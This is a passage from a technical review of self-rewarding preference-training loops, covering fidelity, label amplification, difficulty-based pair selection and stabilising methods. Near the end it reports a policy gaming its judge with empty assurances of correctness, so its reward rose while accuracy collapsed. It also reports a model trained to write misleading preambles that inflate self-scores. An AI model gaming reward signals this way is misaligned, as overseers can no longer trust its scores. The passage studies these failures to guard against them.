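He and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers and explicitly excluded general self-rewarding methods from their analysis. The same feedback should also occur with preference pairs in some cases. DPO has the same optimal solution as the penalised objective, so if the labels favour answers that are already more probable under the policy, training will make those answers steadily more probable. Majority votes produce labels of this kind. Implicit reward does too, because an answer that has gained probability also scores higher in the next round.

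A prompted judge fits the theory less well, since it can give a high grade to an answer that the policy rarely writes. Open-ended questions also have no majority answer for training to converge on. A preference loop typically labels thousands of pairs at a time and stops after three or four rounds, while He and colleagues took new votes at every step for hundreds of steps. We therefore can't use their step counts to predict when a DPO loop will fail.

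In preference loops, the two answers being compared can also become too similar. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues took rejected answers from an earlier model. In their experiments, the ordinary loop's decline looked more like a slowdown than the collapse they describe. Its Arena-Hard score fell only from 9.4 to 8.8 in the fourth round, which is within the margin of error.

One of their comparison methods did rise and then fall. The model graded its own answers and learned to imitate the best ones, without using rejected answers. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.7% to 9.6% in two rounds, then dropped to 6.6% by the fourth. The pattern can therefore occur outside maths and without majority voting, although this example used imitation rather than DPO.

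### Self-reward fidelity

Sharpening theory says that the outcome depends on whether the model's preferences are right, but it doesn't say how right they need to be. Zhu and colleagues tested this for loops in which a prompted model judges its own answers. Their measure, self-reward fidelity, compares the model's score r with an oracle's score o, both between 0 and 1:

fidelity = average of ( 1 − |o(x, y) − r(x, y)| ), over answers y from the current policy

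With yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the two agree. The answers have to be on-policy because a judge can do well on a fixed test set but badly on what the policy writes now. Fidelity can fall even if the judge stays the same, because the policy may start to write answers that are harder to judge.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and questions about safety. In each of three rounds, the model wrote five answers per question, judged each one safe or unsafe, and trained with DPO on the resulting pairs. OpenAI's GPT-5 served as the oracle, and answer quality was the share of answers it rated safe. For a harmful request, a safe answer meant a refusal.

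Before any interference, the model's verdicts agreed with GPT-5's on 84.8% of answers. Zhu and colleagues then changed the fidelity directly by flipping a fraction ε of the correct verdicts in the first round:

initial fidelity = 84.8% × (1 − ε)

With ε = 0.15, for example, fidelity starts at 72.1%. In other runs, the researchers corrected some of the wrong verdicts instead. The model, questions and training recipe stayed the same, so differences between runs should come mainly from the labels.

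Answer quality, which started at 89.9%, improved when initial fidelity was high and fell when it was low. With no flipped labels, quality rose to 92.2% after three rounds, and fidelity rose to 91.1%. Correcting wrong verdicts raised quality further, to 95.6%. When initial fidelity was 80.6%, quality rose by only 0.3 points. It fell by 6.1 points when initial fidelity was 76.3%, and by 13.3 points when it was 72.1%. When initial fidelity was 17.0%, quality collapsed to 11.6%.

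The last figure is dramatic but not very informative, since most verdicts are reversed at 17% fidelity and the loop therefore trains the model to prefer unsafe answers. The range from 72% to 81% matters more in practice, because a loop there starts with mostly correct verdicts and still gets worse or barely improves.

The useful range also depends on the model and the task. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B started at 71.8% fidelity on the same questions, and its answer quality fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds without any flipped labels. When Zhu and colleagues corrected at least 30% of its wrong verdicts, raising fidelity to about 80% or more, the model improved for a round or two and then levelled off. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B improved slightly from an initial fidelity of 78.5%.

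None of these figures is a general passing threshold, partly because fidelity depends on how many of the judged answers are good. GPT-5 rated 89.9% of the 8B model's first answers safe, so a judge that called every answer safe would have scored 89.9% on fidelity. That is higher than the model's own 84.8%, but such a judge would have produced no preference pairs.

### Wrong labels and their amplification

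Wrong labels would also harm a policy trained with a separate judge, so Zhu and colleagues ran a control to measure how much harm the loop adds. In the control, the policy kept learning, but a frozen copy of the initial model did the judging. They flipped labels only in the first round, which was identical in both versions, so any further loss in later rounds came from the model's own verdicts.

The table shows changes in answer quality in percentage points. The first-round figures follow from subtracting the later change from the total.

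| Initial fidelity | First round (shared) | Next two rounds, self-judging | Next two rounds, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | +1.9 | −1.6 | −0.1 |
| 76.3% | +1.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

At 72.1%, the flipped labels did almost no damage at first. The self-judging model then lost 12.8 points in two rounds, while the model with the frozen judge lost 0.1. At 80.6% and 76.3%, answer quality rose in the first round and then fell, so checking only the first round would have missed the decline.

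The losses don't always grow as fidelity falls. At 67.8% fidelity, the self-judging model lost 9.2 points after the first round, less than it lost at 72.1%. The exact sizes may therefore vary from run to run, but the gap between the two versions is too large and consistent to dismiss.

The amplification can also help the model. Without flipped labels, the self-judging version ended with slightly higher answer quality than the frozen one (92.2% against 91.5%). Its fidelity rose to 91.1%, while the frozen judge's stayed at 84.8%.

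Zhu and colleagues explain both directions by the weights that writing and judging share. Let g be the gradient of the loss that trains the answers, and h the gradient of a loss that measures errors in judging. A small training step of size η changes the judging loss by approximately

change = −η · ⟨g, h⟩

The inner product ⟨g, h⟩ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. With η = 0.1 and an inner product of 0.4, the judging loss falls by 0.04, so learning to answer better also improves the judge. If wrong labels turn g far enough to make the inner product −0.4, the judging loss rises by 0.04, and the worse judge then labels the data for the next round.

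In Zhu and colleagues' measurements, the two gradients mostly agreed when the oracle labelled the answers, and often conflicted when training concentrated on prompts that the model judged badly. But the calculation covers only one small step, and they leave to future work a proof that the effect must build up over many rounds. The evidence for repeated amplification comes from the frozen-judge experiment.

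### What the theoretical guarantees cover

A more optimistic account comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, who prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a weak start. In their version of the loop, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current policy. The loss is a variant of DPO that fits the size of the difference between two rewards. With this reward, the best solution for each round is

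π_new(y|x) ∝ π_old(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results. After three rounds, the answers that began at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 would be at 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. The most likely answer gains more slowly than under majority voting because the reward gap between it and the second most likely answer is small at first.

The proof needs several conditions. Training must be able to reach the exact best solution in every round. The policy must give its most probable answer at least a probability c, on every prompt and in every round, and must keep that answer ahead of the next one by a log-probability margin of at least γ. The theorem also needs a small β, which allows large steps. If p is the probability that the final model gives to its own most probable answer, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

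P( p ≤ 1 − δ ) ≲ 1/(γδ√n) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here n is the number of answer pairs in each round, T is the number of rounds, and δ sets how close to certainty the model must come. κ₀ describes the starting model and is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most probable answer. If that probability is 0.40 on every prompt, κ₀ is 2.5, and if it is 0.01, κ₀ is 100. A single round can fail badly when κ₀ is large compared with n. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the effect of a poor start fades.

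The definition of c weakens that conclusion. Since c is the lowest confidence on any prompt in any round, including the start, 1/√c is at least √κ₀. A starting model with low confidence therefore still raises the first term after the second has vanished.

The bound also becomes too loose to be useful for long answers. If the most probable answer has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003 and 1/√c is at least 194. With γ and δ both at 0.1, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, each round would need about 380 million pairs before the bound fell below 1. The model in the proof also writes answers of a fixed length, so the proof doesn't cover the shift to very short answers that He and colleagues observed when they rewarded probability.

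Both theories prove that repeated self-reward concentrates probability on an answer the model favours, and both predict fast early gains that level off. They interpret this convergence differently. Fu and colleagues call it self-correction and a safeguard against collapse, but their theorem doesn't depend on whether the favoured answer is correct. A rise in that answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.93 would count as a success even if the answer were wrong. Under its assumptions, the theorem does rule out the failure in which the model stays undecided however long it trains. In the failures in the other experiments, however, the model grows more certain as its answers get worse.

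## Should hard examples be sought when the model writes the labels?

A model learns little from examples it already gets right. In Liao and Melero's translation experiment, replacing easy terminology examples with hard ones raised term accuracy by 11 points. But a model that labels its own data is most likely to mislabel the hard examples. Zhang and colleagues' 7B model did little better than chance when it evaluated answers to medical exam questions, so a team that chose those questions for their difficulty would train on nearly random labels.

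A short calculation shows how much depends on the labeller. Suppose the policy's implicit reward favours one answer with probability p, measured against the same reference model that DPO uses. Suppose also that this confidence is accurate, so the policy is right on a share p of such pairs. Leaving out the factor β, DPO gives a pair a weight of 1 − p if the label agrees with the policy and p if it doesn't. With a perfect outside labeller, the average push towards the better answer is

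p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

If the policy labels the pairs itself, every label agrees with it and every weight is 1 − p, but a share 1 − p of the updates go in the wrong direction. The average push is then

p(1 − p) − (1 − p)(1 − p) = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

| Policy's confidence p | Average push, outside labels | Average push, self-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 0.13 |
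| 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Outside labels help most on pairs where the policy is undecided, but the policy's own labels don't help there at all. Its own labels help most when it is 75% sure, and they can do harm if it is overconfident. For example, if the policy is right on only 40% of the pairs where it is 75% sure, the average push toward the right answer is (0.4 − 0.6) × 0.25 = −0.05, so training makes its answers worse.

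### Measures of difficulty

Difficulty can refer to the policy, the labeller or the prompt. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, measure difficulty by the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, which is the margin in the DPO loss. The smaller the gap, the harder the pair. They compute it with a separate model that has already had preference training and an earlier checkpoint of that model. They keep the gap's sign, so the pairs that count as hardest are those where the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward, contrary to the label.

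Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measure a pair's difficulty by its validation loss. They split a dataset in half, train a model with DPO on one half and compute its loss on each pair in the other. They repeat this with new splits and average each pair's losses. The loss rises as the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses shrinks, so if the same model computed both the loss and the gap, they would give the same ranking of pairs by difficulty.

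The score margin is the difference between a labeller's ratings of the two answers in a pair. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that about half the pairs in UltraFeedback have a margin of less than one point. A small margin means that the labeller saw little difference between the answers, but the policy may still strongly prefer one of them.

Other measures rate the difficulty of the prompt. *HS-STAR* (Xiong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 solutions to each maths problem with a known answer and used the share that were correct. For open-ended prompts, *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) averaged a reward model's scores for ten sampled answers. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave questions about images to four models and kept those on which the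 models did not reach a consensus. The difficulty of a prompt doesn't determine how hard its answers are to compare, since a hard prompt can still produce a pair with an obvious winner and two answers to an easy prompt can be equally good.

### Evidence for choosing hard pairs

Qi and colleagues selected the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps from four preference datasets, then trained an 8B Tulu 3 model with DPO. People labelled one of the datasets, SHP, and automated systems labelled the other three. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

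| Dataset | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The selected pairs beat the random ones on all four datasets, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. Each lead is small enough to be chance, but the fact that all four favor the selected pairs is some evidence of a real effect. The comparison with the full datasets is less informative, because on Skywork even training on a random tenth of the pairs did better than training on all of them. This suggests the full-data training used the extra pairs poorly.

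The same selection worked less well for training separate reward models. For all four datasets, reward models trained on the selected tenth scored lower on RewardBench's reasoning questions than those trained on all the data. With Skywork, the score fell from 83.5% to 61.4%. In tests on SHP, keeping 10–15% of the data worked best, and keeping only 5% cut the overall score from 70.6% to 62.8%.

In translation, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRPO*, combined two requirements. The better translation must be clearly better according to outside quality scores, and the model must be more likely to write the worse one. One version of their selection score adds the two quantities:

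CR+ = K · [ R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻) ] + [ log π₀(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x) ]

R is the average score from two learned quality metrics, and K, set to 50, puts the two terms on a similar scale. A second version, CR×, multiplies the two brackets instead. The method samples 64 translations of each sentence and takes the one with the highest R as the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, it takes the translation that gives the highest selection score among those to which the model assigns a higher probability than the chosen one.

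Suppose the best translation has a quality score of 0.90 and a log-probability of −30, and another has 0.80 and −24. CR+ for this pair is 50 × 0.10 + 6 = 11. The model is about 400 times as likely to write the worse translation, so the pair contains a mistake that the model would often make. A third translation has a quality score of 0.70 and a log-probability of −35, so the model is already less likely to write it than the best one. Its CR+ would be 50 × 0.20 − 5 = 5, and the method would discard it.

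Cui and colleagues trained ALMA-7B, a translation model, on pairs from 24,314 sentences. They evaluated it partly with COMET-22, a metric they had not used to select the pairs. Across ten translation directions, the average COMET-22 score rose from 85.6 to 86.2 when they selected pairs with CR+, which combines quality difference and probability. It rose to 85.9 when they used either one alone. The gains are small, but the combined score did better than either part.

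### When hard examples make training worse

Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by score margin and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. Performance fell as the margins got smaller. They attribute this to DPO's tendency to lower the probability of both answers when the two are very similar.

MixDPO first trains the model with DPO on pairs whose scores differ by at least 0.5. It then trains the model to imitate the chosen answers from the other 7,387 pairs, which are the hard ones. This did better than using DPO on all the pairs. Imitation doesn't depend on which of two good answers is slightly better, so a doubtful label does less harm.

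Gao and colleagues found stronger evidence against training on hard pairs. They tested four models of 7–9 billion parameters on two datasets, with three random seeds each. Dropping the pairs with the highest validation loss (40% of one dataset and 50% of UltraFeedback) improved all four models. They report AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates 9–16% higher than with ordinary DPO. However, they chose how much of UltraFeedback to keep based partly on results from the same test prompts, which may have inflated the gain.

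To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of one dataset. Performance still dropped, and they conclude that wrong labels are not the main cause. But flipping helps only if more than half the labels are wrong. If the labels were close to random, they would be just as unreliable after flipping.

They favour the explanation that some pairs are beyond a model's capacity. In tests with Qwen2.5, keeping 64% of the data worked best for a 3B model, while keeping 81% worked best for a 14B one. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with hard prompts. They used an outside reward model to label the policy's own answers, and compared the hardest quarter of UltraFeedback's prompts with random samples of the same size from the rest. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

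| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The hard prompts improved every model, but they helped the two weaker ones less than easier prompts did. Adding the hard quarter of the data to the rest slightly lowered those two models' results. Using a 70B model's answers as the chosen answers for hard prompts did not solve the problem, but being off-policy may have limited the value of those answers.

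Ko and colleagues also favour easy pairs. Their filtering method, SeRA, uses almost the same quantity as Qi and colleagues do, but keeps the pairs with the largest gaps. It beat training on all the pairs for several model families and four loss functions. Ko and colleagues compute the gap with the policy being trained, whereas Qi and colleagues use a separate model. This difference may help explain the opposite results, but neither study tests that.

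Very hard problems teach little even when known answers remove most doubt about the labels. Xiong and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen model with DPO on correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Training only on problems that the model solved more than 87.5% of the time, or less than 12.5%, gave much worse results than training on all the problems. Training only on the problems between those two rates gave results 0.2 points better than training on all of them.

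Part of the reason is arithmetic. A preference pair needs one correct solution and one incorrect one. If the model solves a problem with probability q, eight samples include both kinds with probability

1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

This is 99% when q is 50%, but only 34% when q is 5% or 95%. Extra sampling helps on hard problems up to a point. *DAST* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sampled more solutions to harder questions and improved on ordinary self-training, but a balanced mix of difficulty levels worked better than one with too many hard questions.

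### Prompts on which the model misjudges its answers

In all these experiments, the labels came largely or entirely from outside the model being trained. Zhu and colleagues tested a self-rewarding loop that concentrates training on prompts the model judges badly. For each prompt, they sampled several answers and averaged the gap between the model's scores and an oracle's. This disagreement score equals 1 minus the model's self-reward fidelity on that prompt. With yes-or-no verdicts on five answers, two mismatches give a score of 0.4. The researchers then drew 3,000 prompts, favouring those with the highest disagreement scores but adding a little random noise. The model still labelled its own answers during training.

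This measures disagreement over labels, not the difficulty of the question. A model might correctly refuse a harmful request every time but label its refusals as unsafe. The question is then easy to answer, but the disagreement is as high as possible. If the model always answers a question badly and labels those answers as bad, the disagreement is zero.

The table shows answer quality, the share of answers that the oracle accepted, before training and after three rounds.

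| Model and task | Before | Usual prompts | High-disagreement prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, safety | 88.6% | 45.4% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety | 89.9% | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 62.4% | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 32.2% | 34.6% | 28.9% |

The fall from 88.6% to 39.9% is the largest, but most of it would have happened anyway, because the same model fell to 45.4% with the usual prompts. The 8B model gives a clearer comparison, because its loop improved answer quality by 2.3 points with the usual prompts and reduced it by 15.4 points with the changed ones.

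Most of that loss came from updating the judge along with the model. In the first round, answer quality fell by 2.5 points whether the judge was the current model or a frozen copy of the original. Over the next two rounds, it fell by another 12.9 points with the changing judge but rose by 0.3 points with the frozen one.

A team without an oracle can't select prompts by disagreement, but it can select those where the judge is unsure. Zhu and colleagues tried this, scoring the uncertainty for each answer as 4v(1 − v), where v is the judge's probability of a positive verdict. The score is 1 when v is 50% and 0.36 when v is 90%. Training on the most uncertain prompts consistently did less damage than training on those chosen with the oracle, probably because uncertainty misses the cases where the judge is confidently wrong.

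### Does the source of the label explain the results?

One rule that could reconcile these findings is that hard examples help when the labels come from outside the model and do harm when the model writes its own labels. The table compares this rule with the evidence.

| Study | Source of labels | Effect of harder examples | Fits the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | People and outside models | Slightly better than random pairs | Yes |
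| Cui and colleagues | Outside quality metrics | Better | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | The policy | Worse, though selected by disagreement | Yes, with that caveat |
| Xiong and colleagues | Known answers | Best at middle difficulty | Partly |
| Xue and colleagues | Known answers | Better in a balanced mix | Partly |
| Pang and colleagues | Outside models | Worse with DPO, useful for imitation | No |
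| Gao and colleagues | Existing datasets | Worse | No |
| Xiao and colleagues | Outside reward model | Worse for weaker models | No |
| Ko and colleagues | Mostly existing datasets | Worse | No |

Outside labels don't guarantee that hard examples will help, because the outside labeller may also be unsure, or the task may be beyond the policy. The evidence better fits a narrower rule that a useful hard example is one the policy gets wrong but can learn, and one the labeller can judge clearly. Cui and colleagues' pairs come close to this, since the model sampled both translations and the quality metrics clearly separated them.

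Yu and colleagues also combine hard prompts with clear labels. They select questions on which models disagree, then have strong models write a checklist for each question. A judge model scores the policy's answers against the checklist, and they keep only pairs of answers whose scores differ widely. The judge is an open model of the same size as the policy, so any outside knowledge comes from the checklists. On three visual benchmarks, filtering with checklists raised the average from 81.1% to 82.7%, while filtering by outcome alone lowered it to 75.8%. This comparison supports using clear labels but doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing hard questions.

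A self-labelling model has trouble meeting the first two conditions together, because the policy and the labeller are the same model. CRPO shows this in an extreme form. If R were the model's own log-probability, CR× would become

−[ log π₀(y⁺|x) − log π₀(y⁻|x) ]²

This is never positive, so the method would find no pairs to train on. A prompted judge can do better, because a model may detect a mistake that it would make itself. But when its judgements are uncertain, it is safer to leave the pair out. *ConsistRM* (2026) does this when training a judge on its own labels. It compares the judge's current preference with the average of the judge's earlier pseudo-labels for the same input, and assigns a label of zero if they conflict.

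Another way to separate the roles of labeller and policy is to give the labeller information that the policy lacks. In Yeo and colleagues' document-based pairs, the questions that pass the filter are hard for the policy but easier for the same model when it can read the document.

The main evidence for the half of the rule about self-labels is Zhu and colleagues' experiment, which selected prompts directly for bad labels. A fuller test would train the same policy on easy and hard prompts, using its own labels in some runs and outside labels in others. None of these studies did this.

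## What keeps a self-labelling loop stable?

A self-labelling loop can decline even on ordinary prompts, and it declines faster when the model misjudges its answers to some of the prompts. Most remedies change one part of the loop, such as the weight of each label, the judge or the pairs of answers. Others add a small amount of trusted outside information.

### Training less hard on doubtful labels

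Ordinary DPO treats every label as certain. Its loss for a pair with margin m is −log σ(m), which keeps falling as the margin grows, so a policy can become almost certain of a wrong label. Noise-tolerant versions of DPO allow for mistakes. The simplest uses label smoothing, which assumes that a fraction ε of the labels are wrong and includes both possibilities in the loss:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m)

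This loss is lowest when σ(m) = 1 − ε, which for ε = 0.1 is a margin of ln 9, or about 2.2. At a margin of 3, ordinary DPO still widens the margin, with a weight of 0.047 (leaving out β). The smoothed loss has a weight of 0.9 − σ(3) = −0.053, so it narrows the margin.

Smoothing helps much less when the policy has ranked a pair correctly and the label is wrong. At a margin of −3, the weight is 0.95 under ordinary DPO and 0.85 with smoothing. Smoothing also weakens correct labels, so applying it only to doubtful pairs helps.

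Kim and colleagues smooth the least certain 10% of pairs in their implicit-reward method. When they measured certainty with the current policy, the length-corrected win rate rose only from 14.4% to 14.7%. It reached 15.4% when they used an exaggerated version of the policy, with logits

h̃ = (1 + λ)h − λh₀

Here h and h₀ are the logits of the policy and the reference model, and λ falls from 1/2 in the first round to 1/8 in the third. DPO computes both sets of logits anyway, so this adds almost no computation. But a one-point gain on AlpacaEval can be due to chance. Exaggerating a policy's preferences also won't reveal a mistake the policy already makes with confidence.

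### Agreement between rounds

Instead of assuming a value for ε, Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, estimate it from the loop. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, and both the current model and the previous round's model rank them by implicit reward. If two answers are about equally good, the two models will often rank them differently. The agreement rate C then sets the weights in the loss:

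loss = −C log σ(m) − (1 − C) log σ(−m)

C is the share of answer pairs that both models rank in the same order. Five answers form ten pairs, so if the models agree on eight, C = 0.8 and the loss is lowest at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.4. Wang and colleagues prove that this kind of loss is equivalent to ordinary DPO plus a penalty that pulls every preference towards 50%.

Agreement between rounds shows that a preference is stable, but the preference may still be wrong, because the two models share most of their training and can easily make the same mistake. In Zhu and colleagues' safety experiments, CREAM reduced but did not prevent the damage to Llama-3.2-3B on the usual prompts. Answer quality fell from 88.6% to 56.4% after three rounds with CREAM, compared with 45.4% for the ordinary loop.

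Answer quality also declined with CREAM in both stress tests. One test used the high-disagreement prompts that had harmed the ordinary loop. In the other, a separate model learned to write a short preamble for each prompt that raised the scores the policy gave its own answers without changing the oracle's verdict. The table shows answer quality before training and after three rounds with CREAM.

| Model | Before | High-disagreement prompts | Misleading preambles |
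|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 54.7% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.9% | 80.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6% | 71.2% | 58.7% |

A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, still scored above 91% in both tests. CREAM finished with higher answer quality than the ordinary loop in all eight combinations of model and test. But on general-knowledge questions with misleading preambles, Llama-3.2-3B's answer quality fell to 11.4%.

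### Agreement between two kinds of reward

A model that can grade answers and has been trained with DPO can label a pair either with a prompted judgement or with its implicit reward. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that the two disagreed on about half the pairs in an ordinary self-rewarding loop with Mistral 7B. The prompted judge was probably the main problem, because it was right on only about 50% of the benchmark pairs for which it gave a usable verdict, and a judge that guesses will disagree with any other labeller half the time.

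The method, SCIR, labels each pair both ways during training and uses it for DPO only if the labels agree. A second loss pulls the two preference probabilities together when at least one is confident. This loss also rewards confidence, because otherwise both probabilities could settle at 50%. SCIR averages the judge's verdicts over two prompts and both orders of the answers to make them less sensitive to wording and order.

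The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral 7B.

| Source of labels | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Implicit reward | 10.7% | 10.4% | 12.5% | 14.2% |
| Outside reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| SCIR | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |

With the prompted judge alone, the early gain disappeared by the third round, while SCIR kept improving. SCIR's answers doubled in average length, but the win rates are adjusted for length. In the third round, removing the agreement filter lowered the win rate from 24.9% to 22.4%, and removing the second loss lowered it to 22.7%. Neither part alone accounts for most of the gain. On an instruction-trained Mistral model, SCIR gained 12.8 points in the first two rounds but only 0.2 in the third.

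Both rewards come from the same weights, so they can agree on a falsehood. Training them to agree could also make their agreement less informative. Zhou and colleagues found no sign of this on the instruction-trained model, where the labels both rewards agreed on became more accurate over the rounds. But their test pairs covered chat, safety and reasoning, not specialist knowledge that the model lacked.

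### Freezing or slowing the judge

In Zhu and colleagues' control experiment, freezing the judge prevented nearly all of the later damage from wrong labels, because training could no longer make the judge worse. But a frozen judge keeps its original weaknesses, and the policy can learn to exploit them. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) rewarded a policy according to how strongly a judge answered "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" When the judge was a frozen copy of SmolLM3 or Gemma 3, the policy's accuracy on school maths rose and then began to fall.

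A slowly updated judge is a compromise. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, use a second copy of the model, called the teacher, to label maths problems by majority vote. After each training step, the teacher's weights move a little towards the policy's:

new teacher = α · old teacher + (1 − α) · policy

If α is 0.99, the original teacher still accounts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the average after 100 steps. So if the policy suddenly gets worse, the change takes time to affect the labels. In the actual method, α rises during training, so the teacher follows the policy quickly at first and more slowly later.

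Another version of Co-rewarding pairs each question with a rephrased one. It uses the majority answer to each to label answers to the other, so the policy can't rely on an answer that depends on one wording.

Zhang and colleagues report stable training in settings where other self-rewarding methods collapsed. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 58.6% accuracy on four maths benchmarks with ordinary majority voting, and 60.3% with either version of Co-rewarding or with true answers. Combining the two versions gave no further gain. Neither version corrects an error that the teacher shares with the policy or that persists when the question is rephrased, and if the policy gets worse and stays worse, a slowly updated teacher will eventually get worse too.

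### Keeping updates away from the judge

Zhu and colleagues' Projection Decoupling Defense lets the judge change but limits how much training on answers can alter its verdicts. It starts with 16 questions and the model's own answers to them. For each one, it computes

verdict score = log p(positive verdict) − log p(negative verdict)

The gradients of these scores show which changes to the weights would alter the verdicts. Let Q be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors covering those directions. The method then removes a fraction α of the proposed update g along them:

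new update = g − α · QQᵀg

For example, suppose the model has two weights, the verdicts depend only on the first, and the proposed update is (3, 4). With α = 0.5, the method halves the change to the first weight and keeps the full change to the second, so the update becomes (1.5, 4). In a real model this holds only approximately, so the method recomputes the directions at the start of each round.

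The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's answer quality and self-reward fidelity after three rounds on high-disagreement prompts.

| Method | Answer quality | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.9% | 84.8% |
| Ordinary loop | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| CREAM | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Projection | 85.2% | 82.2% |
| Frozen judge | 87.7% | 84.8% |

Removing randomly chosen directions instead gave an answer quality of 79.9%, so the choice of directions matters. Projection beat a frozen judge in some cases, such as on Qwen2.5-7B, where it ended at 81.7% compared with 79.4%. On the usual prompts, it raised Llama-3.2-3B's final answer quality from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below its starting 88.6%. Projection also improved CREAM under both stress tests, so the two methods can work together.

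Projection needs no trusted labels and added only 2.4% to the training time, but it removes useful changes to the judge as well as harmful ones. On high-disagreement prompts, 76% of what it removed, measured by squared size, would have made the judge worse. On the usual prompts, 45% would have made the judge better and 40% worse.

The 16 examples also need to resemble the task. When Zhu and colleagues took them from safety questions, the method raised answer quality by 10.7 points on safety but only 2.8 on general knowledge and 3.2 on school science. A team working on medical terms should probably take its examples from medical questions.

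### Keeping the pairs informative

Some loops stall because the policy no longer learns much from the preference pairs. Temporal self-rewarding addresses this by taking rejected answers from an older model. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in SPIN, which always marks the answer from an existing dataset as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected.

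DNPO makes two changes. The first is dynamic sample labelling, in which GPT-4o-mini scores both answers and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer. GPT-4o-mini rated about 30% of the answers rejected under SPIN's fixed rule at least as good as the chosen ones.

The second change adds noise to the reference model's logits for the rejected answer. A small network learns how much noise to add to reduce the margin, while the policy learns to increase the margin. If the margin is 3, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.047 (again without β). If the noise reduces the margin to 1, the weight rises to 0.27, so the pair has more effect on the policy.

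Over three rounds, DNPO raised Zephyr-7B's average on six benchmarks from 58.7% to 61.2%, while SPIN stalled at around 58.6% after its first round. Llama-3.2-3B improved less with DNPO, from 51.4% to 52.8%. Both of DNPO's changes helped when Yang and colleagues tested them separately.

DNPO isn't pure self-labelling, because it depends on GPT-4o-mini for its labels. Yang and colleagues also describe the answers in their dataset, UltraChat, as human-annotated, but language models wrote its conversations.

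The examples show a risk in relying on this judge. One prompt is a question about the wooden box a wine comes in, but it gives no details of the box. The SPIN model replied that it didn't have those details, while the DNPO model invented dimensions and a felt lining. Yang and colleagues present this as an example of DNPO doing better. DNPO did improve Zephyr-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, but a team training a model on specialist terms would not want to reward invented details. Adding noise strengthens a pair's effect whether or not its label is right.

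### A few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts also tested how much outside information a loop needs to avoid collapse. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, judged its own answers to school maths problems. Its reward was the log-probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost as high as when training with true answers.

With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three frozen judges from other model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

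Including the correct answer in the judge's prompt for a random share of the problems worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%, which would be 50 known answers in a set of 5,000 problems.

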